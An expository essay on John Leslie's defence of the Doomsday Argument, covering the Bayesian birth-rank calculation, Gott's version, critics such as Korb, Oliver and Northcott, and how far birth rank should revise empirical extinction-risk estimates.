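# John Leslie's defence of the Doomsday Argument as a revision of empirical risk estimates

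## The Doomsday Argument and the charge of armchair prophecy

The Doomsday Argument concerns how long humanity will last. It starts from the birth rank of whoever considers it, which is that person's position in the order of all human births. For people alive now, this is about 60 billion. If humanity dies out within a century or two, we will have occupied a fairly ordinary place in human history. If it spreads through the galaxy and lasts for millions of years, we will have been among the very earliest humans. Defenders of the argument conclude from this contrast that our birth rank should raise our estimate of the probability that humanity will end early.

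The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised the Doomsday Argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. He was already known for the "anthropic principle", under which anyone who generalises from observations must allow for the fact that observers can find themselves only where observers can exist. The Doomsday Argument applies the same thought to our place in time. The philosopher John Leslie brought it into print, expanding on what Kopf, Krtous and Page (1994) call Carter's "largely unpublished lectures". Leslie had not heard the lectures and worked "only from rumours about how Carter was running it", as *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* quotes him, and philosophers still disagree about how closely the published version follows Carter's reasoning. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* traces the first printed statement to an article by Leslie in the *Bulletin of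 the Canadian Nuclear Society* for May 1989. More than a dozen papers followed, and then Leslie's book *The End of the World* (1996), which reaches the argument only in its fifth chapter, after three chapters on the dangers facing humanity and one on why human history is worth prolonging.

Carter eventually stated the conclusion in public, in a June 2004 talk titled *Anthropic principle in cosmology*. He credited the thesis to Leslie and the astrophysicist Richard Gott, and thought it unlikely that many more people will live after us than have lived already. In his view, either some catastrophe will cut our numbers off fairly soon, or they will decline gradually, in which case the decline must start even sooner but could last longer.

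### Urns and Bayes' theorem

Expositions of the argument usually begin with urns. In Bostrom's version (*Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, 1996), two urns stand in front of you, one containing ten balls and the other a million. The balls in each urn are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and you don't know which urn is which. You draw a ball at random from the left-hand urn, and it is number 7.

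Before the draw, you had no reason to favour either urn, so the probability that the left urn was the small one was 50%. The chance of drawing number 7 is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one. Your draw was therefore 100,000 times more likely if the left urn is the small one, and the probability that it is rises from 50% to 99.999%.

That figure comes from Bayes' theorem. Under the theorem, an observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that the observation is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The philosopher Mark Greenberg, who reviewed Leslie's book for the London Review of Books in 1999, gives the example of raised umbrellas in the street. They support the hypothesis that it is raining because they are more likely in rain than under a clear sky. The probabilities here are credences, a person's degrees of belief.

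The arithmetic is simplest with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival, so a probability of 50% makes odds of 1 and a probability of 80% makes odds of 4. The theorem then reads:

odds after the observation = multiplier × odds before the observation

The multiplier, which statisticians call the Bayes factor, is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Carter wrote the theorem in this form in a 1983 paper on the evolution of intelligent life. For the urns, the multiplier is 1/10 divided by 1/1,000,000, which is 100,000. The odds started at 1 to 1, so they end at 100,000 to 1.

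### From balls to births

Now replace the balls with people. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of the book *Anthropic Bias*, considers two hypotheses about the total number of humans who will ever live. Call them Doom Soon, on which the total is 200 billion, and Doom Delayed, on which it is 200 trillion. Treat your birth rank as the number on the ball. Then:

probability of your rank if Doom Soon is true = 1 / 200 billion

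probability of your rank if Doom Delayed is true = 1 / 200 trillion

multiplier = 200 trillion / 200 billion = 1,000

The multiplier is the same for any rank up to 200 billion, not just 60 billion. A person with that rank exists under both hypotheses, and Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, calculates that the chance of having any given rank is inversely proportional to the total. So it hardly matters that Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, put our rank nearer 50 billion and add that the figure depends on who counts as human in prehistory. The choice of totals matters much more. Northcott, in *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, uses 100 billion and 10 trillion, which lowers the multiplier to 100.

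To yield a probability, the multiplier must be combined with an empirical prior, the probability of Doom Soon that one would estimate from known dangers before taking birth rank into account. Leslie bases this prior on such dangers as nuclear war and new diseases. The resulting probability, called the posterior, varies with the prior. Somebody who began by thinking Doom Soon and Doom Delayed equally likely would end with odds of 1,000 to 1 for Doom Soon, or about 99.9%.

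Bostrom argues that the improbability of your rank does not affect the calculation, which depends only on how the rank's probability differs between the two hypotheses. This is his answer to the objection that every rank is improbable and that there is nothing remarkable in your being the 60 billionth human, since somebody has to be. The probabilities differ because you might have found a rank that ruled out one of the hypotheses. Leslie illustrates this with a thought experiment in which you wake in an isolation chamber, having forgotten when you were born. Suppose you give Doom Soon and Doom Delayed equal credence. If Doom Delayed is true, 999 in every 1,000 humans come after the 200 billionth, so you should think there is nearly an even chance that your rank is above 200 billion, which would refute Doom Soon. You then learn that your rank is 60 billion. Doom Soon has survived a test it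 might easily have failed, so it must be more probable than it was before.

The calculation depends, however, on treating ourselves as though we had been drawn from an urn, which we were not. Leslie's informal version of the principle is that, without evidence to the contrary, we should think of our position as "fairly typical rather than highly untypical". Bostrom replaces this with the more exact Self-Sampling Assumption, under which one should reason as if one were a random member of all the observers who will ever actually exist. In the Doomsday Argument, these observers are human beings.

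The case for the assumption rests largely on examples. Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* describes a hundred cubicles with one person in each. Ninety cubicles are blue on the outside and ten are red. You are in one and must guess its colour. If everyone bets on blue, ninety people win, compared with about fifty if everyone bets by tossing a coin. So it seems right to be 90% confident that your cubicle is blue, as if someone had picked you at random from the hundred.

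In a version closer to human history, the cubicles are numbered from 1 to 100. A fair coin toss determines whether they all get an occupant (heads) or only the first ten do (tails). You find yourself in number 7. The chance of that was one in ten on tails and one in a hundred on heads, so the multiplier is 10 and your credence in tails should rise from 50% to about 91%.

The argument does not require an actual lottery. Brewer and his co-authors compare the assumption to the position of a professor who writes a program to analyse its user's memories. If the universe contains N observers, the professor cannot predict which of them is at the keyboard, and so gives each a probability of 1/N. This assignment is enough to yield the factor of 1,000. Greenberg and others dispute whether we are entitled to think of ourselves in this way.

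### Gott's version

Gott arrived at a Doomsday Argument independently and published it in *Nature* in 1993. It belongs to a more general method, the "delta t argument", for estimating how long anything will last from how long it has lasted already. Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. If his visit fell at a random moment in the Wall's life, there was a 95% chance that it fell in the middle 95% of that life, with at least a fortieth already gone and at least a fortieth still to come. If exactly a fortieth has gone, the future is 39 times as long as the past; if exactly a fortieth remains, the future is 1/39 as long. There was therefore a 95% chance that the Wall would last between eleven weeks and 312 years more. It came down twenty years after his visit.

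For humanity, time has to be measured in births, because the population has grown so much that a randomly chosen human is much more likely to have lived late in history so far than early. Bostrom applies Gott's rule to 60 billion past births. Dividing that number by 39 and multiplying it by 39 gives the two ends of a 95% interval, about 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion births still to come. Converting births into years requires a guess about future populations. If 12 billion people lived for 80 years each, there would be 150 million births a year, and the interval would run from about ten years to a little under 16,000. On the same guess, the probability that the species ends within 1,200 years is 75%. Gott also put the probability that we will colonise the galaxy at about one in a billion, because if we did, our descendants would outnumber everyone born so far by at least a billion to one.

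None of these figures is based on anything known about weapons, diseases or asteroids. Gott's interval follows exactly from Bayes' theorem with a prior proportional to 1/N, where N is the total number of humans. That prior is a standard way of expressing ignorance even of N's order of magnitude. Bostrom regards the omission of an empirical prior as a crucial flaw. Someone whose gang plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight, and has already loaded the explosives into the truck, would be foolish to estimate the monument's future from its age. Gott does accept some limits on the method. A wedding guest, for example, should not use it to forecast how long the marriage will last, because the guest came specifically to see it begin. But Bostrom argues that we have plenty of relevant information about the human species too.

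Gott's version is a forecast in a way that Leslie's is not, because anyone who can count past births can get an interval from it, whereas Leslie's formula gives no probability of doom without an empirical prior. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, likewise distinguishes shifting probability towards theories on which our species ends earlier from claiming to predict the total duration of any process. Even so, Brewer and his co-authors observe that Gott's reasoning and most Bayesian analyses agree that the total number of humans is probably not greater than our birth rank by a huge factor.

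### The complaints

Bostrom reports that most people who meet the argument think at first that something must be wrong with it. The physicist Freeman Dyson objected strongly to it in *Nature* in 1996, which Carter attributed to wishful thinking. Much of the hostility takes the form of a charge of armchair prophecy, which combines several independent complaints.

One charge against the Doomsday Argument is that it predicts doom. Leslie's own publisher, Routledge, gave this reading some encouragement. Its description of *The End of the World* asks whether we are in imminent danger of extinction and answers, "Yes, we probably are". Times Higher Education's *Reasons to be fearful* (1996) reported that Leslie suspected, "on probability grounds", that humanity might already have had two minutes of its allotted three. Northcott, writing for philosophers, also calls the argument a "strikingly pessimistic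 prediction". Greenberg's review, however, grants that the argument gives neither a date for doom nor a specific probability of it.

Greenberg raises the complaint that the argument has no evidence behind it, remarking that it may seem preposterous to reach such a conclusion "by armchair reasoning from the mere fact of our being alive now". He says the argument does not rely on evidence in the ordinary sense or on anything peculiar to our present situation, and would have yielded the same conclusion at any point in human history. He is right at least that a Roman senator, using totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion people, would have arrived at the same multiplier of 1,000. Greenberg warns against dismissing the argument on this ground alone, and his considered objections are different. Northcott states the complaint more flatly, saying that the prediction rests "solely on a priori argument".

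Another objection is that the argument is fatalistic, since if it is right there is no point in trying to prevent extinction. Bostrom's primer sums up this view as "because we're doomed anyway", but rejects it. In a mailing-list exchange with Bostrom in July 1997, the writer Damien Broderick described an "implicit charge of quietism or defeatism" against Leslie, but thought that Leslie escaped it. The cosmologist Peter Coles (2009), however, wrote in a blog post called *The Doomsday Argument* that war or environmental catastrophe may leave the planet barren, but that people could in principle prevent this because "the future is in our hands". He therefore rejected what he called "a very strange argument".

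The last critic cannot see how the argument could have any bearing on our future, which is nearly the opposite of the fatalist's assumption that it somehow settles our future. On this view, wars, epidemics and asteroids have physical causes, and a calculation about birth ranks is not among them. Northcott reports that several reviewers of Leslie, whom he does not name, asked how an abstract probabilistic argument "could possibly influence concrete causal processes". He considers this worry broader but less decisive than his own, which is that good empirical estimates of a risk leave the Doomsday Argument with nothing to revise.

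## Leslie's reply: known dangers set the estimate and birth rank revises it

Leslie does not think that anyone could work out the probability of human extinction from birth rank alone. The estimate has to come from the study of particular dangers, and birth rank then changes it. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, a magazine article that appeared shortly before his book, sets out this reply in miniature. It has four steps:

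1. Known dangers give early human extinction some probability, which may be small.
2. If humanity does end soon, we have lived at a fairly ordinary point in its history, since roughly one in ten of all humans so far are alive now. If it lasts for many more centuries at its present size, perhaps one human in 10,000 will have lived when we did. If it colonises the galaxy, the share may be below one in ten million.
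3. By Bayes' theorem, our actual place in history favours early extinction.
4. Our credence in early extinction should therefore be higher than the dangers alone would make it.

In the article, Leslie claims only that we should hesitate to consider ourselves "so highly exceptional" if we can believe without much difficulty that nuclear war, ozone loss or some other disaster will soon wipe us out. If early extinction were very hard to believe, that hesitation would have to give way. Bostrom notes in *The Doomsday Argument* that, on Leslie's view, a person who starts out extremely confident of humanity's long survival might remain fairly confident. For example, if the empirical prior for Doom Soon is one in 100,000, a multiplier of 1,000 yields a posterior of only 1%.

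### The dangers behind the prior

Most of the article is about the dangers. Nuclear weapons had outlasted the Soviet Union and were spreading to poor nations, and Leslie thought the danger of accidental war might be higher than ever. Gene splicing could produce essentially new diseases, which an aggressor could spread as aerosols. The vaccines meant to protect the aggressor's own people might fail. Natural diseases worried him too, because they develop new strains in cities and travellers carry these around the world. When myxomatosis first reached Australia, it killed 998 of every 1,000 infected rabbits.

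Leslie feared that ozone loss would harm the ocean's phytoplankton, and that warming would release methane, which would cause more warming. Other dangers were more speculative. A new particle accelerator might make a lump of quark matter that turned everything it touched into more of itself. The accelerator might also jolt space out of a "metastable" state, like a ball knocked out of a hollow on a hillside, and start a bubble that would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy the galaxy. Tiny self-copying machines might overrun the planet, though probably not for two or three centuries. Leslie considered ordinary computers a nearer threat. They helped control nuclear weapons, and several artificial intelligence researchers had suggested that it might be good if computers replaced people entirely.

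Six years later, in *'Doom soon' scenarios*, Leslie (2002) named biological warfare as the most likely cause of early extinction. He added that an accident might be enough, citing Australian researchers who had recently created, by mistake, a mousepox that killed every mouse it infected.

Leslie used the dangers in the 1996 article to estimate a 5% probability of extinction within five centuries. He called this a "guesstimate", though not one "pulled out of thin air". He gave no separate probabilities for the dangers, so readers cannot reconstruct the figure.

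The book contains much more detail, but its total is hardly more exact. The engineer Ronald Bracewell complained in Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996) that Leslie discussed risk assessment at length, then declined to combine the separate risks and just told readers what he felt inclined to say. Bracewell was right that combining risks is routine. If seven independent dangers each have a 0.7% chance of killing everyone within five centuries, the chance that at least one will do so is about 5%. But standard actuarial methods would have made Leslie's total look more precise without making it much more reliable, because actuaries work from records of deaths and nobody has a record of human extinctions. Leslie's catalogue also has two entries for "something-we-know-not-what", one natural and one man-made, and any number assigned to these would be a guess.

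So the prior is empirical in a modest sense. It is one philosopher's judgement, but evidence about weapons, viruses and the climate is relevant to it, and a disarmament treaty or a new pathogen should change it.

### How far birth rank moves the estimate

Taking birth rank into account multiplies the odds of Doom Soon, not its probability. A prior probability of 5% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying these odds by 1,000 gives 1,000 to 19, or about 53 to 1, a probability of 98%. Bostrom uses these figures in *The Doomsday Argument* to illustrate Leslie's version of the calculation.

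Leslie's own estimate ended up nowhere near 98%. After considering the argument, he raised his probability of extinction within five centuries from 5% to 40%. The odds went from 1 to 19 to 2 to 3, which takes a multiplier of only about 12.7. The posteriors for several priors and multipliers are:

| Empirical prior | Multiplier 12.7 | Multiplier 99 | Multiplier 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
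| 1% | 11% | 50% | 91% |
| 5% | 40% | 84% | 98% |
| 20% | 76% | 96% | 99.6% |

How well Leslie's reply answers the charge of armchair reasoning depends on which column's multiplier is right. With a multiplier of 1,000, people whose priors range from 1% to 20% all end up more than 90% confident of Doom Soon. Although they have studied the dangers and their estimates differ by a factor of twenty, they reach nearly the same conclusion. The critics then have a point, even though the calculation formally includes a prior. With a multiplier of 12.7, the same people end up anywhere from 11% to 76% confident, so whether they should think extinction likely still depends on the evidence about the dangers.

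The source of a multiplier as low as 12.7 is unclear. At 150 million births a year, five more centuries would add 75 billion people to the 60 billion born so far, for a total of 135 billion. If there were a single rival hypothesis, a multiplier of 12.7 would put its total at about 1.7 trillion, which humanity would reach in some 11,000 years. Leslie had much larger populations in mind. His contrast between one in ten and one in 10,000 implies a multiplier of 1,000, and galactic colonisation implies more than a million. The 1996 article does not explain why he revised his estimate by so much less than these multipliers would require. In *Risking human extinction* (1999), Leslie refers to a "weakened form" of the argument that allows for an indeterministic world, but the 1996 article does not mention indeterminism.

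A smaller multiplier also makes sense, independently of indeterminism, because some of the many alternatives to extinction within five centuries differ little from it. Humanity might last another thousand years and reach a total of about 200 billion people, which would make our birth rank nearly as probable as a total of 135 billion would. If someone gives a ninth of their remaining credence to this future and the rest to a galaxy full of people, the multiplier for extinction within five centuries drops from a million or more to about 13. The factor of 1,000 in the standard example is so large partly because the example includes no total between 200 billion and 200 trillion.

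Leslie's book contains bigger shifts. Northcott reports a calculation there that raises a 1% credence in early doom to 50%, or even to 99%, which requires multipliers of 99 and about 9,800. Yet Leslie's overall verdict is milder in the book than in the article. Bracewell quotes him as inclined to put the chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". If he again started from a 5% risk, a final risk of 30% would imply a multiplier of about 8.

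Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*, credits Leslie with a 5% prior for extinction within 200 years and a 70% chance that we will colonise the galaxy. The 5% figure does not match Leslie's article, where it covers five centuries. The 70% figure is probably also a slip, since the 70% that Bracewell quotes is for lasting five centuries, which is much easier than colonising a galaxy.

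A 70% chance of colonisation would also fit badly with the rest of Leslie's views. To reach it with a multiplier of 1,000, he would have had to start with a credence in Doom Soon of about 0.04%. In his 2002 article, Leslie put the chance of surviving for millions of years at about 80% before considering birth rank, which leaves 20% for an earlier end. He then concluded that doom "quite probably" awaits us before galactic colonisation has properly begun. In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (Leslie 2010), he likewise holds that the chances of colonisation "cannot be high".

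### Korb and Oliver's objections

Critics often attack the argument as though it had no prior. Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver published several objections of this kind in the journal *Mind* in 1998. In one, you number the minutes of your life from the moment you first realised that the Doomsday Argument could apply to your own lifespan. You have only just begun counting, so by the same reasoning, they say, "you should expect to die before you finish reading this article".

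Bostrom, in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, answers that Korb and Oliver ignore how unlikely you already were to die in the next half-hour, so even a considerable shift in that probability should not make you expect it. He gives no figures. If your chance of dying within thirty minutes is, say, one in ten million, and you will otherwise live for another forty years, or 21 million minutes, then the multiplier is about 700,000 and the posterior about 7%. Korb and Oliver's conclusion does not follow, but 7% is still an absurdly high estimate of a healthy person's risk of dying while reading an article.

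Bostrom therefore needs his further reply that the argument should not be applied to a single lifespan. We know roughly how long other people live. A long life contains more moments than a short one, so the fact that the present moment belongs to you is some evidence that your life is long. This cancels the evidence for a short life that comes from the moment being early. We have no comparable knowledge of how long other intelligent species last, so Bostrom does not think the same cancellation applies to humanity.

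Korb and Oliver also object that we can make the expected human population as large as we like by giving equal credence to every total up to some maximum and then raising the maximum. Bostrom replies that this objection would work equally well against any forecast of extinction, including those that don't use birth rank. By the same reasoning, people frightened by the Cuban missile crisis could have dismissed their fear by considering larger possible populations. The prior has to come from an assessment of the dangers, and Bostrom says that "the doomsayer and the non-doomsayer use the same prior probability". They disagree about the multiplier, which is 1 for someone who rejects the argument.

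He also finds it implausible to give every possible total equal credence. A total between 100 billion and 500 billion seems to him much more probable than one in an equally wide band starting at 10²⁰.

Even with equal credences in every possible total, birth rank shifts the estimate substantially. In Korb and Oliver's example, the possible totals run from 1 billion to 2,048 billion in steps of a billion, and you are the 60 billionth human. Bostrom says that birth rank reduces the expected population from 994 billion to 562 billion, or by over 43%, but his first figure leaves out the 60 billion people already born and his second includes them. If both figures count only future people, the expected number falls by almost half, from 994 billion to 502 billion. The probability that the total will be 200 billion or less rises from 7% to 34%, which multiplies the odds by about 7.

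These results also weaken their objection that a sample of one is "catastrophically" small unless we artificially restrict ourselves to two hypotheses. In the example, nearly two thousand hypotheses are compatible with your rank, and one observation still moves the odds by a factor of seven.

Another objection is that guesses based on birth rank are unreliable. Imagine a population that dies out after 1,000 individuals, each of whom guesses that the total will be no more than twice their own rank. Then 501 are right and 499 are wrong, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Bostrom points out that this is the boldest guess on which they would accept an even bet, so they should not expect to gain much by it. If they guess no more than three times their rank, 667 are right, and if they guess no more than thirty times, 967 are. The guessers also use only their rank, as in Gott's version,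 whereas Leslie would have them consider the dangers as well.

Korb and Oliver also think it far-fetched to treat anyone as a random draw from the whole species. They argue that our genes almost completely determine our place in the birth order, since nobody's DNA could have existed before that of their ancestors. Bostrom grants this, but thinks it shows only that a DNA test would be another way to find out one's birth rank. He borrows a thought experiment from Leslie's book, in which three people of one sex are reared in one century and five thousand of the other sex many centuries later. You know that you are one of these people and that you are female, but not which group was female. If everyone bets that the larger group was of their own sex, five thousand win and three lose. Someone who refused to reason this way because their genes had settled their sex would give up that advantage.

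### Fatalism and physical causes

If the prior depends on dangers, people can lower it by reducing the dangers. Leslie hopes that anyone the argument convinces will be more willing to try. Bostrom's suggestions in *The Doomsday Argument* include nuclear disarmament, an early-warning system for meteors and greater care with high-energy physics experiments. Leslie likewise argues in 2010 that, although the chances of colonising the galaxy cannot be high, we should work to make them as high as possible. He also accepts Coles's remark that the future is in our hands, which Coles offered as a reason to reject the argument.

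The arithmetic supports Leslie's view that precautions are worthwhile, though a large multiplier leaves more reason for pessimism. Suppose that precautions cut the prior probability of Doom Soon from 5% to 1%. With a multiplier of 12.7, the posterior falls from 40% to 11%, so the precautions remove 29 percentage points of risk, where someone who ignored birth rank would have credited them with removing four. With a multiplier of 1,000, the posterior falls only from 98% to 91%. That is still worth having, since the chance of escaping Doom Soon rises from about 2% to 9%. But smaller improvements would make little difference. Cutting the prior from 5% to 4% lowers the posterior by less than half a point, and we would have to get the prior below 0.1% before survival became more likely than not.

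This assumes that we know the precautions will work. Suppose instead that they have a 50% chance of working, and that the prior probability of Doom Soon is 1% if they work and 5% if they don't. Our birth rank is then evidence that they don't work, because it is more probable if Doom Soon is more probable. Credence that they work drops from 50% to 41% with the smaller multiplier and to 18% with the larger one. To that extent, the argument gives the fatalist some support. Yet taking the precautions still lowers the posterior probability of Doom Soon, from 40% to 28% with the smaller multiplier and from 98% to 97% with the larger one.

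The reviewers who asked how an abstract argument could influence physical causes were treating a credence, or degree of belief, as if it were an objective chance, the probability an event has whatever anyone believes. Learning one's birth rank is supposed to change what one should believe about a war or an epidemic without making either more likely to happen, just as seeing raised umbrellas changes what one should believe about the weather without affecting the clouds. Bostrom makes this point about observers in remote galaxies, who have "zilch effect" on the physical chances of anything on Earth. In special circumstances, however, our beliefs about them could rationally affect our beliefs about a coin toss nearby.

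The comparison with umbrellas is imperfect, however. Umbrellas are evidence of rain because rain makes people open them, but an extinction in the year 2400 would not have caused anyone alive today to be the 60 billionth human. We would have the same birth rank if humanity lasted for a million years. If birth rank is evidence about the future, it is because of the Self-Sampling Assumption, which no study of the dangers can establish.

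## Whether a well-founded risk estimate should be revised

If the Self-Sampling Assumption is correct, it applies to every estimate of extinction risk, however good. Leslie's starting figure of 5% was a guess, and few people will object if he revises it. It is harder to accept that birth rank should change an estimate based on careful measurement.

People can mean different things by a 5% risk. Someone may know that the objective chance of a disaster is 5%, as with the chance of drawing the one marked card from a shuffled pack of twenty. Someone else may have little idea what the chance is, suspect that it could be tiny or enormous, and settle on 5% as an average. Both have a credence of 5%, but they should respond differently to new evidence. Seeing a coin land heads should slightly raise your credence that the next toss will land heads if you think the coin may be biased, but not if you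 know it is fair.

### Northcott's asteroid

Northcott tests the Doomsday Argument on an estimate that no expert disputes. In the example, astronomers discover a large asteroid that will reach Earth within days. They cannot measure its path exactly, so they put the probability of a collision at 50%. A collision would kill everyone, and nobody can prevent it. Northcott argues that if birth rank changes the 50% estimate, the Doomsday Argument contradicts the astronomers about the asteroid's path. If birth rank does not change it, the argument is irrelevant, because it was interesting only as a reason to revise empirical estimates.

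Northcott adds two variants. In the first, a second asteroid is heading for Mars, also with a 50% probability of impact. A collision there would hardly affect the human population, so birth rank changes the estimate for Earth but not for Mars, although the physical evidence is the same for both. In the second, a quantum event with two equally probable results, Up and Down, decides whether Earth survives. The 50% now follows directly from well-confirmed physical law, and he thinks anyone who departs from it is committed to believing in miracles.

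Northcott gets one detail wrong. He says that the Doomsday Argument would lower the 50%, because birth rank by itself suggests that humanity will last much longer than a few days. That is true of Gott's version but not of Leslie's, which multiplies the astronomers' odds. At 150 million births a year, five more days would add about two million people to the 60 billion born so far, and Gott's rule gives a probability of only about 0.003% that humanity will end so soon.

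Suppose the total number of humans will be 60 billion if the asteroid hits and 200 billion if it misses. Our birth rank is 3.3 times as probable if it hits, so the odds of a collision rise from even to 3.3 to 1, and its probability from 50% to about 77%. If a miss would lead to 200 trillion people, the probability rises to 99.97%. No choice of totals could make our birth rank evidence for a miss, because extinction this week would give the smallest total compatible with our being here.

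The dilemma remains when the revision goes in the other direction. A figure of 77% contradicts the astronomers just as 25% would. The two asteroids still get different probabilities on the same physical evidence, and Up still gets a probability that quantum physics does not give it. Northcott also imagines that the astronomers raise their estimate to 75% after some hours of further observation. Leslie's rule would raise it again, to 91%, and it is no easier to believe that birth rank should increase the estimate than that it should reduce it.

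Northcott allows that the Doomsday Argument might escape his objection by setting our initial probabilities before we have any empirical evidence, which would then revise them. This reverses Leslie's order. Northcott grants that the order makes no difference to the numbers, but he thinks it matters philosophically, because evidence may overrule a prior opinion but a priori reasoning may not overrule evidence. Birth rank would still have no influence on the risk estimate if we had good measurements of the asteroid, though it might have some where the empirical estimate is uncertain. For the actual future of humanity, he suspects that our knowledge of evolution, supervolcanoes, asteroids and war has long since outweighed any influence from birth rank.

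To show how swamping works, he averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. In his example, the astronomers' estimate is 50% with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the Doomsday Argument's is 0.1% with a standard deviation of 0.1. The weighted average is 49.995%.

Leslie uses birth rank to multiply the odds of doom, not to average estimates. A multiplier of 1,000 takes a 5% risk to 98%, whether we consider birth rank before or after the other evidence. Evidence can outweigh that multiplier only if it points very strongly to survival. Even a large body of evidence does not do this if it leaves the risk at 5%.

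Brewer and colleagues offer a similar reassurance. They accept that birth rank favours smaller totals, but they call the factor "relatively modest" and say that it moves strong priors less. Their example is a woman who finds that she is the last human alive. Counting backwards, she is number one, which favours hypotheses on which few people lived before her. They accept this inference, but she would know so much about past populations that her credence would already be concentrated on a narrow range of totals, and the inference would hardly change it. But in the asteroid case, even exact measurements leave credence evenly split between two very different totals, and the same modest factor raises credence in the smaller one from 50% to 77%.

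Northcott is nevertheless right that precision matters. A concession of Leslie's helps to explain why.

### Leslie's concession

Leslie conceded in his book that the future may differ from an urn, which contains a definite number of balls before anyone draws one. If the world is indeterministic, there may not yet be any fact about how many humans will ever live, and comparisons with urns may work "only rather poorly". He thought that in that case the argument would lose some of its power but keep "considerable force".

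*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* quotes Leslie's thought experiment on this question. You are in a room with as many people as will have been born before 2150. God throws two dice, and nothing determines the result in advance. On a double six, God creates nobody else. On any other throw, God fills a second room with 90,000 times as many people. Leslie says that if you know the dice are fair, finding yourself in the small room does not change the probability of a double six, which remains one in 36. The urn calculation would have made it 99.96%. But if you have good reason to suspect that the dice are loaded, being in the small room does suggest a double six. Leslie thought we are in this second position, because nobody knows the exact chance that humanity will survive for any given time.

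In the abstract of *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument* (Leslie 1997), Leslie held that even the weakened argument can give us reason not to think that a long future "is as good as determined". Two years later he described the world as "probably indeterministic", so he thought we should probably use the weakened form. In *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (Leslie 2008), he went further and allowed that in such a world the argument might not support any strongly pessimistic conclusion. He was then defending the possibility of an endless afterlife, which the full argument threatened.

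None of this says how much weaker the argument becomes. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* supplies a formula. It treats each possible chance of early doom, x, as a theory about what happens to species like ours. If the theory is true, a fraction x of these species die out after 200 billion births and the rest reach 200 trillion. The share of all their members who are among the first 200 billion of their own species is then:

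200 billion / (200 billion × x + 200 trillion × (1 − x)) = 1 / (1000 − 999x)

Only one in 1,000 people is that early if x is 0, but everyone is if x is 1. To take birth rank into account, you multiply your credence in each value of x by this share, rescale the results to add up to 100%, and use them to work out a new average chance of doom.

If you know that the chance is 5%, there is only one value to weight, and your credence stays at 5%. Suppose instead that your credence is about 95.5% that the chance is 1% and about 4.5% that it is 90%, which also averages to 5%. The formula gives weights of about 1/990 for a chance of 1% and 1/101 for a chance of 90%, so your early rank is nearly ten times as probable if the chance is 90%. Your credence that the chance is 90% therefore rises from 4.5% to about 32%, and your credence in early doom rises from 5% to about 29%.

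The result depends heavily on how far apart the possible chances are. In every row below, the average before considering birth rank is 5%:

| Possible chances of early doom | Credence in early doom after considering birth rank |
|---|---|
| 5%, known | 5% |
| 4% or 6% | 5.01% |
| 1% or 50% | 8% |
| 1% or 90% | 29% |
| 1% or 99% | 79% |
| 0% or 100% | 98% |

The bottom row is the ordinary urn calculation, in which doom is either certain or impossible and we don't know which. If the possible chances of doom were instead 1% and 94%, the estimate would rise from 5% to 40%, as Leslie reported, though nothing in his article suggests that he arrived at those figures this way.

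The paper's examples start with an average risk of 50%. Equal credence in every chance from 0 to 1 raises it to 86%. Credences that favour middling chances raise it to 66%, and credences that favour the extremes raise it to 97%. The revised estimate always stays within the range of chances one initially thought possible. These results assume that we don't follow the Self-Indication Assumption, which gives extra credence to theories on which more people exist.

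Northcott argues that if birth rank may not alter a precise estimate, it may not alter a vague one either. An estimate of a coin's bias from ten tosses is less certain than one from a hundred, but that is no reason to depart from the first. He asks defenders of the Doomsday Argument to say where, between the asteroid and our actual situation, revision becomes acceptable. The formula removes the need for such a point, because the revision starts at zero and grows as the possible chances spread apart. The revision never requires a miracle, because it changes only our opinion of what the chance is.

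The formula also protects the astronomers' estimate from revision, which Leslie's own version of the concession does not. The asteroid's path may already be fixed, with only the measurements inexact, so there may already be a fact about whether it will hit. Leslie would then have to treat the case like an urn, whose contents are already fixed, and let birth rank change the estimate. The paper argues that he gave indeterminism too much weight. On its account, birth rank has no effect when we know how often cases like ours end in early doom, whether or not our own outcome is already settled. If half of all civilisations with the same measurements get hit, the probability stays at 50%.

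In *Reasoning about doom*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a device that will destroy humanity if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and ensure that humanity survives for millions of years if the digit is odd. Nobody has measured the digit, so it seems reasonable to give an even digit a probability of 50%. Taking birth rank into account then makes it almost certain that the digit is even, which Schwarz finds unreasonable. The formula does not resolve this case if the constant is the same everywhere, because the device would then destroy either every civilisation that built one or none of them.

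The galaxy-destroying bubble in Leslie's catalogue is a danger of this kind, because the laws of nature either allow an accelerator to start one or they do not. With a multiplier of 1,000, a credence of 1% in this disaster would become 91%. By contrast, we know roughly how often large meteor impacts occur from craters and telescope observations, so birth rank should hardly change that estimate. Even the weakened argument therefore has its greatest effect on the dangers we understand least. This offers some reassurance to people who trust well-founded estimates, but it also means that the most speculative entries in the catalogue may dominate the total risk.

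### Credence and known chance

Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, gives a more general reason for not revising known chances. He begins with the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which your credence in an event should usually equal its chance if you know that chance. The exceptions are cases where you have what Lewis called "inadmissible evidence". For example, if you have seen a fair coin land tails, you should no longer give heads a credence of 50%.

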